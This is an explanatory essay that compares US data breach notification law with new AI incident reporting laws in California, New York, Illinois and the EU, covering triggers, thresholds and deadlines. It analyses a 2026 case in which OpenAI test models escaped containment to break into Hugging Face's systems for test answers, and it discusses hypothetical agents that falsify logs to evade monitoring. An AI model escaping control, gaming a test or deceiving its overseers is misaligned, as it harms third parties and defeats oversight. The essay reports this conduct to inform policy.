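# What data breach notification design teaches for AI incident reporting

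## How breach notification works, and the AI reporting laws now in place

A data breach notification law requires an organisation that has exposed personal data it holds to tell the people affected, a regulator, or both. California passed the first one in the United States in 2002, and every state now has its own. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws requiring the companies that train the most capable AI models to report certain failures of those models to a state agency. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also contains two reporting duties.

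The AI reporting laws have almost no track record. California's, the first of the three state laws, took effect in January 2026, and the agency that receives the reports does not have to summarize them for the legislature until 2027. Breach notification laws have been in use for more than twenty years, and their drafters had to decide much the same questions: which events count, who decides whether one has occurred, how soon it must be reported, and who can read the report.

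### A retailer loses a customer file

Suppose that an online clothing shop has 6,000 customers in California and 200 in Oregon, and that an intruder with a stolen password copies a file of their names, card numbers and card security codes. The shop first has to work out whether the file holds "personal information", which state statutes define narrowly. Dempsey's *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*, a commentary for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, traces this to the laws' original purpose of alerting consumers to the risk of identity theft and financial fraud. The definitions therefore list the data used in those crimes: a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, or the details that open a financial account. Some states add medical, biometric or genetic data. The shop would not have had to notify anyone if the intruder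 had taken only browsing and purchase histories. It also would not have had to if it had encrypted the file and kept the key safe, since every state law exempts encrypted data.

This file qualifies, so the shop next considers harm. By Dempsey's count, about 30 of the state laws excuse an organisation from notifying people if the breach has caused no harm and is unlikely to cause any. Oregon's law has this exemption but California's does not, so the shop must notify its Californian customers even if it thinks harm is unlikely. It may send the Oregonians nothing if it investigates and concludes that they are unlikely to suffer harm. The shop makes that judgement itself, though it could hardly reach that conclusion honestly when the file contains card security codes.

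The shop must also tell the California attorney general, because the breach affects more than 500 residents of the state. Oregon's threshold for the same notice is 250, so the 200 customers there don't trigger it. The shop must send the letters within 30 days in California and 45 in Oregon, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey of the statutes by a consumer organisation. A customer who gets one can cancel the card and watch the next few statements. Breach notification was designed for people like this customer, who have a known name and address and can act on the news.

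### From one state to fifty, and beyond consumer law

California's breach notification law, Senate Bill 1386, took effect in July 2003 and was at first the only such state law. Its effect became clear in February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold personal records to identity thieves. ChoicePoint at first notified only Californians, because no other state required notice. After a public outcry, it extended the notices to the rest of the country, and other legislatures began to copy California's law. In 2018, Alabama became the last state to adopt one.

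Congress never passed a general breach notification statute, so companies face some fifty state laws with different requirements. In the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse survey, which counts the District of Columbia as a state, 20 states set a fixed number of days for telling consumers, 36 require a report to the attorney general or another state agency, and 24 let individuals sue over a failure to notify. Dempsey considers it essentially impossible to reconcile the states' various harm tests. He suspects that some companies with a multi-state breach notify whenever they are in doubt, while others notify only when the law clearly requires it.

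Lawmakers have since applied notification requirements more widely. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person, far more than the types of data listed in American laws. An organisation must report a breach to the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and must notify those people only when the risk to them is high.

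A 2009 US statute extended the HIPAA privacy rules to require hospitals, insurers and their contractors to notify patients and the federal health department when they expose medical records.

Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident once they judge it material, meaning important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. A ransomware attack that shuts down a factory can qualify even if no personal data is involved.

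The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a 2022 federal law, directs the government's cybersecurity agency to write rules requiring operators in sectors such as energy, transport and water to report major cyberattacks to it. The agency is to use the reports to help victims and warn others. Operators do not have to report under the law until the agency's final rule takes effect.

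### The parts of a reporting regime

These regimes share five parts. The trigger is the set of facts that creates a duty to report, which for the clothing shop was the copying of an unencrypted file of names and card details. Someone then has to judge whether the facts meet the trigger, and under the breach laws this is normally the organisation that would have to report. The clock sets how long the organisation has to report and when that time starts. The recipient may be a customer, a regulator, the stock market or an emergency agency. The penalty is what the organisation risks by not reporting, and state attorneys general can enforce all of the state breach laws.

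*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries using seven dimensions: the policy goal, the actors who submit and receive reports, the type of incident, whether the risk has turned into harm, enforcement, the anonymity of reporters, and what happens after a report. The last two matter little in consumer breach law, because a company cannot notify its own customers anonymously and state statutes require little of it after the notices go out. Both are important in a system meant for learning from failures, which is closer to the purpose of the AI laws.

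### Incident, hazard and near miss

A breach statute can define a breach by listing the types of data it covers. No such list could cover AI incidents, in which a system might injure a patient, cut off a power supply or unlawfully reject job applicants. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has published definitions for governments to adapt. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) starts from the distinction between actual and potential harm.

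An AI incident, on their definition, is an occurrence or a run of occurrences in which the building, use or breakdown of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
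- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an occurrence that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is an event that could have led to an incident but did not, and the OECD paper classifies near misses as hazards. Suppose a hospital's AI system misreads a unit and recommends ten times the right dose. This is an incident if the patient takes the dose and falls ill, and a near miss if a pharmacist notices the error in time. The system's tendency to misread units is a hazard even when the system is not being used for any patient, because the definition covers circumstances and risks as well as events.

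Perset and Aranda add a severity scale. A serious incident involves death, serious damage to health, or comparably grave harm of the other kinds. A disaster disrupts a whole community, perhaps beyond its capacity to cope. They also say that small incidents can add up to a serious one and that the harm may last a long time.

The OECD's vocabulary is not binding, and the AI statutes use their own terms. The three American states require reports of a "critical safety incident", while the EU requires reports of a "serious incident". Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident, and three of them involve harm that has already happened. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That event could count as only a hazard in the OECD's vocabulary.

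### The AI reporting laws

The state laws apply to very few companies. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun training one. A *large* frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same figures.

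| Law | Who reports | To whom | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; members of the public may | Office of Emergency Services | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers; members of the public may | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers; members of the public may | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | From 1 January 2027 |
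| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of high-risk systems | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | From 2 December 2027 (stand-alone systems) or 2 August 2028 (systems inside regulated products) |

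In early December 2026, only two of the five duties apply: California's and the EU's duty for general-purpose models. None of the five requires the company to write to the people its model harmed, which makes them much more like critical-infrastructure reporting than the clothing shop's breach letter.

California's SB 53 inspired the New York and Illinois laws, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. New York passed an earlier version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, is closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July. Some of the Illinois requirements, including an independent audit, do not apply until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's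 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but the bill set no such later date for incident reports.

AI incident reports in California and Illinois go to the state's emergency management agency, and in Illinois they also go to the attorney general. New York's go to its regulator of banks and insurers, which has received cybersecurity notices from those firms since 2017. California allows 15 days to report, while Illinois and New York allow 72 hours.

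A failure to report can cost a company up to $1 million in California. New York's maximum is the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same figures for Illinois. California and New York require every frontier developer to report, but their penalty clauses name only large ones. A start-up with little revenue that trained a model above the threshold would therefore have to report, but could not be fined under either act for failing to do so.

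One of the EU's two duties depends on the model, and the other depends on how the AI is used. The first applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that this threshold is a tenth of the American figure. The second duty applies to providers of AI systems in sensitive fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, regardless of how much computing power went into the systems.

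The second duty, in Article 73 of the Act, was due to apply from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the rules that say which systems are high-risk, but it binds only the providers of such systems. The natural reading is therefore that it binds nobody until those rules apply, and the table follows that reading.

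Congress has enacted no equivalent law. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counted nearly 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures and 150 state laws by July, but found no federal approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. It also lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

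The state laws allow developers to comply by following a federal reporting rule, under certain conditions. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow that rule satisfies the state duty as long as it complies. New York has the same arrangement but also requires a copy of each report when the federal authority receives it. The Illinois bill, in the version before final passage, accepted a federal rule only if that rule also required independent audits. Many state breach laws make a similar allowance for hospitals and banks that already follow federal notification rules.

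## Harm thresholds and strict triggers

California's breach law has a strict trigger. The clothing shop must send notices once someone has taken the listed data, whether or not the shop expects harm. Oregon's law has a harm threshold because it exempts harmless breaches.

Anyone drafting an AI incident law faces the same choice between a strict trigger and a harm threshold. California, New York and Illinois mostly chose a narrower rule than either, requiring a report only once harm has happened.

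### The case for each trigger

A company that has lost customer data has reason to hope that the loss was harmless, because notices cost money, invite lawsuits and put customers off. A strict trigger keeps those motives out of the decision to notify customers. It is also easy to enforce, since an investigator needs to establish only what the intruder copied and whether the company had encrypted it. And it lets customers judge the danger for themselves, which matters because they may know of risks that the company doesn't, such as having used the same password for a bank account.

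One argument for a harm threshold is that people who got a letter about every harmless breach would probably stop reading the letters, including the one that tells them to cancel a card. A breach may be harmless because a clerk emailed a payroll file to the wrong colleague, who deleted it, or because the police recovered a stolen laptop the same day and its logs show that nobody opened the files.

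A company can also often judge whether a breach meets a harm threshold. It knows which data it lost, and the ways criminals use each type are familiar. They can buy goods within the hour using card numbers with security codes, while a list of names and shoe sizes is worth very little. The company can often find out whether the file went to a colleague or to a criminal.

Companies often have to guess whether a breach will cause harm, because they delete their logs or never kept any, and a thief may wait years before using a Social Security number. A legislature can decide who has the burden of proof. Under the HIPAA rules, for example, a hospital must treat an exposure as a breach unless it can show a low probability that anyone compromised the data.

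### The GDPR's two tiers

The GDPR's two harm thresholds differ in their default as well as in the level of risk. An organisation must tell the authority about a breach unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms, so it should report when in doubt. It must tell the people themselves only if the breach is "likely to result in a high risk" to them, which means it need not write to them when it is unsure.

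If an intruder copies names, email addresses and booking dates from a hotel's guest list, he could send the guests convincing fake invoices, so the hotel should tell the authority. If he also gets passport scans and card details, the hotel should tell the guests as well. If a receptionist merely left the list on a desk in a locked office overnight, the hotel need only note the lapse in its own records. The GDPR requires the hotel to record every breach, including unreported ones, so that the authority can check its decisions later.

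European organisations file about 160,000 breach notifications a year under this system. The law firm DLA Piper, which surveys the authorities each year, counted an average of 443 a day in the year to January 2026, up from 363 a day the year before.

Attacks may have become more common, so the total alone doesn't show that organisations report too much. A comparison between countries is better evidence. In the year to January 2025, Dutch organisations notified about 33,000 breaches and German ones about 28,000, although Germany has more than four times as many people. Dutch organisations probably report many events that a German organisation would only write down, since they are unlikely to be five times as careless with data. The penalties also encourage caution. An organisation that fails to report can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while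 one that reports a trivial breach loses only some staff time.

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed raising the lower threshold. Organisations would have to tell the authority only about breaches likely to create a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026), a briefing by the compliance firm Bright Defense. The proposal, which the European Parliament tracks in *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, is separate from the regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

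Under this change, an organisation in doubt would no longer have to report to anyone. Both tiers would also have the same threshold. The authority would hear about the hotel's stolen passport scans but not about the stolen booking dates. If the same flaw in a booking program exposed the guest lists of forty hotels, it might be that none of them had to tell the authority, which could then miss the pattern.

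The EU's data protection authorities accept that loss. In a joint opinion of February 2026, they supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. They opposed the Commission on other matters, including its attempt to narrow the definition of personal data, so they were not simply deferring to it. Their support is better evidence of over-reporting than the totals are, because they read the reports.

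The change had not become law by early November 2026. Two committees of the European Parliament published a joint draft report on the wider proposal in June (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026), and the member states agreed their position on 21 October. White reports that talks between the member states and Parliament can begin once Parliament has settled its position (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The member states' text would extend deadlines and revise which breaches organisations must notify, according to Diario Sabemos (*Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026).

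### The four categories in the state AI laws

California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four kinds of event. One concerns a model's weights, and another concerns control over the model. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

| Event | What else must be true | Is property damage alone enough? |
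|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to the weights, or alters or copies them | Death or bodily injury results | No |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm results | Yes, above $1 billion |
| Loss of control of the model | It causes death or bodily injury | No |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | No harm of any kind is necessary |

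Property damage therefore counts only through the definition of catastrophic risk, which has two parts. The first is scale. The model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The second is conduct. The model must be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
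- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Both parts leave out events that most people would expect a safety law to cover. Suppose an AI agent escapes its operator's control and destroys $300 million worth of a company's data. The statute includes intangible property, so data can qualify, but the loss is below $1 billion and nobody is hurt. The developer therefore has nothing to report unless the agent also deceived it. Or suppose a model used in hospitals makes an arithmetic error and 60 patients die from wrong doses. That is enough deaths to meet the threshold, but the model was not helping with a weapon, committing anything like a deliberate crime or evading control. The state might argue that the model was out of control, since none of the three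 state laws defines "loss of control", but that would be a strained reading of an ordinary mistake.

The category for catastrophic risk is also ambiguous, because it covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" without saying how much harm. The harm probably must reach the scale in the definition, since a risk of mass casualties has hardly materialized when two people are hurt. But a regulator could argue that any injury is enough once a model has, for example, helped someone make a nerve agent capable of killing hundreds.

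Only the deception category applies before anyone has suffered harm, and it is narrow. The model must deceive its developer, not just a customer, and must be trying to subvert controls or monitoring. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test that researchers set up to see whether the model would deceive them. A clear case would be a coding agent working inside the company that copies passwords, then edits its own activity log to hide this from the monitoring team.

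Even an agent that falsifies a log might not be reportable, because the behaviour must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer has to decide whether one falsified log has made a catastrophe materially more likely, so this is a harm threshold, set at catastrophic harm, rather than a strict trigger.

SB 53 also has a rule for emergencies, but it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. A developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it discovers that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, the rule does not cover a theft of weights by people planning an attack next week, because the theft has not yet injured anyone.

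New York and Illinois use the same four categories. New York's final RAISE Act copies them almost word for word, together with the definition of catastrophic risk and a provision that a fall in share value is not property damage. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before final passage, also includes them. Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that the enacted Illinois law makes the same exceptions to catastrophic risk as the other two laws. These exceptions are for information that is already public, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm done in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

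Summaries of these laws often omit the injury condition. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* compares the Illinois reporting duty to state breach notification and lists unauthorized access to weights and loss of control as reportable events, without saying that someone must be hurt. The law as summarized would resemble California's breach statute, but under the actual law, a developer that discovered a theft of its weights would have no duty to report it until the theft led to an injury.

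### How the drafts narrowed

California's bill was broader before its final amendments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes that the bill's supporters had accepted to meet opponents' concerns. One limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". These categories were presumably stolen weights and loss of control, the two that now require death or bodily injury. Other amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed independent audits. However, the casualty threshold for catastrophic risks fell, which broadened the bill. An earlier analysis by the same committee described these risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths.

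New York made a similar change after its legislature had passed the RAISE Act. The 2025 version covered theft or escape of a model's weights, critical failures of its controls, unauthorized use of it, and a model acting on its own initiative. An incident did not have to injure anyone, but it had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor then reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace all its text with California's. The compromise kept several of New York's own provisions, but not its definition of an incident.

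The EU removed potential harm from its definition as well. In the Commission's original proposal of 2021, a serious incident was one that led, might have led or might lead to death, serious damage or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Act as adopted includes only an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
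- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is still much wider than the American one. It has no minimum of 50 people or $1 billion, and it applies regardless of what the system was doing when it caused the harm. Giving 60 patients the wrong dose would count, and so would giving one patient the wrong dose. The agent's destruction of $300 million of data would probably count too, as serious harm to property.

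The fundamental-rights category differs most from the American laws, because it requires neither physical injury nor financial loss and does not include the word "serious". Read literally, it means that a recruitment system that unlawfully rejects a single applicant because of her ethnicity has caused a serious incident. Once the high-risk rules apply, this category could produce more reports than the other three together, and European authorities could face the same volume problem they now have with data breaches.

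The theft of a model's weights is not a serious incident under the Act's definition unless it leads to harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, partly fills this gap. Developers who follow the code are expected to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including the copying of weights.

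### What a developer can see

An injury requirement differs from a harm threshold in breach law. Oregon excuses a clothing shop from notifying customers of a breach if harm is unlikely, so a shop that cannot tell must notify them. SB 53 requires a report of stolen weights only if an injury has occurred, so a developer that does not know whether anyone has been hurt has no duty to report. If breach laws required an injury, the shop would not have to write to its customers until after the first fraudulent purchase, too late to prevent it.

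The developer is also worse placed than the shop to find out about any harm. Suppose it sells access to its model to a software company, which builds an assistant that advises clinics on which patients to see first. The assistant misjudges a patient's chest pain, a nurse sends him home and he dies that night. The developer has at most a record of its model's inputs and outputs, and its contract may prevent it from keeping even that. The clinic knows that the patient died but may not suspect the software. If the developer has published the model's weights, the clinic may be running a copy on its own computers, in which case the developer has no record at all.

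Opponents of SB 53 made much the same observation to argue for a narrower duty. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, reproduces a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups. They wrote that other companies routinely adapt and fine-tune models in ways that could increase risk, and asked that a developer's duties not extend to models that others had substantially modified. But if developers know little about what happens to their models after release, that is also a reason to base the duty on events inside the company, which they can observe.

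One objection to this argument is that it overstates how well companies can judge harm under breach law. A company that has lost a file often doesn't know who took it or what they intend, so its finding that harm is unlikely may be little more than optimism. The difference between breaches and AI incidents is therefore one of degree, but the company can at least reason from decades of fraud cases. Nobody has comparable records of how often a model that falsifies a log goes on to cause a disaster, so the risk judgement in SB 53's deception category has almost no evidence behind it.

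Developers would not need special access to hear of a chemical attack that killed 50 people, but they would also have to connect the deaths with their model. The attacker might have used several models, or a stolen copy, and police might not learn this for months. An SB 53 report must explain why the incident qualifies, including the model's part in it.

The strongest objection is that lawmakers can arrange for the information to reach the developer, as the AI Act does. A company or public body that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A clinic in Europe would therefore have to tell the provider about the patient's death if it recognised the assistant's part in it. The American laws let members of the public report incidents, but they do not require the clinic to tell anyone.

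A trigger that depends on harm can therefore work for AI systems with identifiable users who are required to report problems. It works badly for stolen weights, because the thief will not disclose how he uses them. The developer may be certain of the theft from its own logs but unable to trace the consequences, yet the state laws make the duty to notify depend on those consequences.

### A short list of events that always count

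The alternative is to list a few events that developers must report whether or not anyone has been hurt. Public health has used this approach for decades. The International Health Regulations, a treaty administered by the World Health Organization, require governments to report certain outbreaks because a disease can cross borders before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

Under the regulations as revised in 2005, a government must notify the WHO of even a single case of four diseases:

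- smallpox
- polio caused by wild virus
- human influenza of a new subtype
- severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)

The International Health Regulations combine a strict trigger for a few diseases with a risk test for everything else. A country must report any case of a strict-trigger disease, such as smallpox, even if the patient recovered or infected nobody. For cholera, Ebola, yellow fever and several other diseases, it must assess the event against four criteria and report it if at least two are met: the effect on public health is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk of international spread, or there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. The same test applies to any other event that might be of international concern, including one with an unknown cause.

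An AI law that followed this approach could start by requiring reports of events that appear in a developer's own records. Candidates include an outsider copying the weights of a frontier model, a model breaking into computer systems without authorization, and a model disabling or deceiving its monitors outside a test. The developer would not have to trace any injury or estimate the probability of a catastrophe. An agency could check compliance by asking for the logs, much as an attorney general can ask which file an intruder copied.

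The usual complaint about strict triggers, that they produce too many reports, has less force for AI. European authorities receive 160,000 breach reports a year because the GDPR applies to every employer, school and clinic that holds personal data. Very few companies train models above the thresholds in the state laws, and if a frontier developer repeatedly lost its model weights, the state ought to know. The list of reportable events would still have to be precise. A duty to report any unexpected behaviour would be unworkable, because a model used in millions of conversations a day behaves unexpectedly in many of them.

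A more serious objection is that lists go out of date. By 2002, the WHO's 1969 regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new disease, appeared in southern China that November, and the regulations did not oblige China to report it. The first official report reached the WHO the following February. The WHO responded to this failure with the open-ended questions in the 2005 revision, and it also added SARS to the list.

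Breach laws have gone out of date in the same way. California's original statute covered only data useful for identity theft and financial fraud. The legislature added medical information in 2008, login details for online accounts in 2014, biometric data in 2020 and genetic data in 2022. Companies had been collecting each kind of data for years before the law covered it, and until then they could lose it without telling anyone. A list of AI incidents drawn up in 2023 would probably have included the theft of model weights, but it might well have missed an agent tampering with its own logs.

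A list therefore needs an open category beside it and somebody responsible for revising it. The state laws differ on revision. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but does not mention the definition of critical safety incident. New York's new office must include any recommended changes to the act in its annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois bill required the same of its emergency agency from 2029. Either body could propose making stolen weights reportable without an injury, but only the legislature could change the definition.

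## One intrusion tested against the reporting laws

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the AI reporting duties were in force at the time, California's and the EU's for general-purpose models. The intrusion injured nobody. California concluded that it fell below the state's reporting threshold, and lawyers disagree about whether EU law required a report.

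### The intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could carry out cyberattacks, and it had turned off some of its product safeguards so that the test would show the models' full ability. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, was responsible for most of the activity. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models were looking for the answers to the test and had inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

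The models compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, according to a later technical report by OpenAI. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and they downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other online services.

| Date (2026) | Who learned of it |
|---|---|
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion, stops it and informs law enforcement |
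| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI says that it is notifying the other services whose accounts its models used |

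Hugging Face, the victim, found the intrusion before OpenAI, the developer, did. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

### California and New York

California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The event fell outside three of the law's four categories because it lacked the harm they require.

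Loss of control is the most natural description of models that leave their containment environment and attack a company nobody asked them to attack. However, that category also requires death or bodily injury, and the intrusion caused neither.

The intrusion doesn't fit the category for catastrophic risk either, for a similar reason. The models carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which is conduct the definition lists, but they killed no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The category for weights doesn't apply because the models took credentials, data and code rather than weights.

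That leaves deception, the only category that does not require harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine its conditions one at a time in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The OpenAI models got around their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available, and when the commentary appeared in July, the public did not know whether they had tried to hide their actions.

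Later evidence makes deception look less likely. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters describes a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference in August. On his account, concealment was not the main problem. Some of the models' written reasoning apparently identified their actions as illegitimate, but OpenAI's monitoring, which would have had to search millions of records, missed this.

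The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it. The intrusion began during a test, but that test was meant to measure hacking ability on a contained task, so Arnold and Llerena think the event arguably meets this condition.

They consider the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential for harm, and an intrusion with no injuries and limited financial loss falls far short of mass casualties. One could argue in response that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, and that OpenAI's models had just carried one out, in an incident OpenAI called unprecedented. But the statute sets no threshold for how much the risk must rise, so a developer would have had a respectable argument for not reporting.

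A compulsory report might have added little to OpenAI's voluntary statement of 21 July. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary, and the statement already contained more than that.

New York's RAISE Act would probably have made no difference if it had been in force, because it defines a critical safety incident the same way. If the event had qualified, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it. Even if that period had started on 19 July, when OpenAI detected the activity that led it to discover the intrusion, the deadline would have been 22 July, the day after its public announcement.

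The broader 2025 version of the RAISE Act came much closer to covering the intrusion, because the models' controls failed and the models acted on their own initiative. OpenAI would still have had to consider whether the intrusion showed an increased risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

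### The European Union

The EU's reporting duty was in force in July, although the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It had not reported two other incidents, one involving the software registry RubyGems.

OpenAI filed a report, but the law may not have required it to. A company may report out of caution, and the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, a Lawfare analysis by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026), concludes that the event was reportable but that future ones may not be. Küsters thinks this one probably fell outside the duty to report. Whether OpenAI had to file depends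 on three articles of the AI Act.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. Küsters applies the exemption because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. The opposing argument relies on an exception in the same article for testing in real-world conditions, which is not exempt. Once the models were inside Hugging Face's systems, they were certainly operating in the real world. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exception applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test. The Act's definition of real-world testing favours Küsters, because it describes a temporary trial conducted to gather data, and OpenAI was not conducting a trial on Hugging Face.

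Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Küsters reads this duty as covering only models already on the market, and the prototype had not been released. But DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product, available in Europe, and that its provider has a duty to report serious incidents.

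This is a better argument than the one from real-world testing. Article 2(8) exempts only testing before a model's release, and OpenAI had already released this one. OpenAI could reply that the prototype carried out most of the intrusion. Oddly, the argument also implies that the same intrusion might not have been reportable if OpenAI had tested the prototype alone. Developers usually test their most capable models before releasing them, so the exemption would often apply when the risk was greatest.

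Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta (2026) argue in *AI Goes Off Script* that the intrusion may have had none of these results. Harm to property is the most likely to apply, since Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected servers, but the harm would have to be serious. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, though Fischer and Presta note that this guidance is not binding.

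Whether the intrusion was a serious incident under the Act could depend partly on whether it was also a personal data breach. EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right, and the Act's category for infringements of fundamental-rights law sets no minimum severity.

### Breach notification law

Breach laws put the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data. Hugging Face was therefore responsible for sending any notices about this intrusion, and OpenAI had no duty under those laws, even though its models carried out the intrusion. Intruders are normally criminals who would not comply, so the drafters of breach laws had no reason to impose duties on them. AI reporting laws can impose duties on the developer of the intruding model because the developer is a known company with records of what the model did.

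Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether personal data was involved. The company was still checking whether partner or customer data was affected and promised to contact any affected parties directly. OpenAI's account of what its models obtained mentions credentials, internal data and code, but no customer records. The credentials Hugging Face listed were ones its own services used, and state breach statutes do not treat a company's internal passwords as personal information. The four accounts on other services are harder to judge, because their owners may have stored personal information in them.

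On the published facts, then, breach law probably required no notices. This seems typical of such events, because Fischer and Presta observe that most of the reported attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data.

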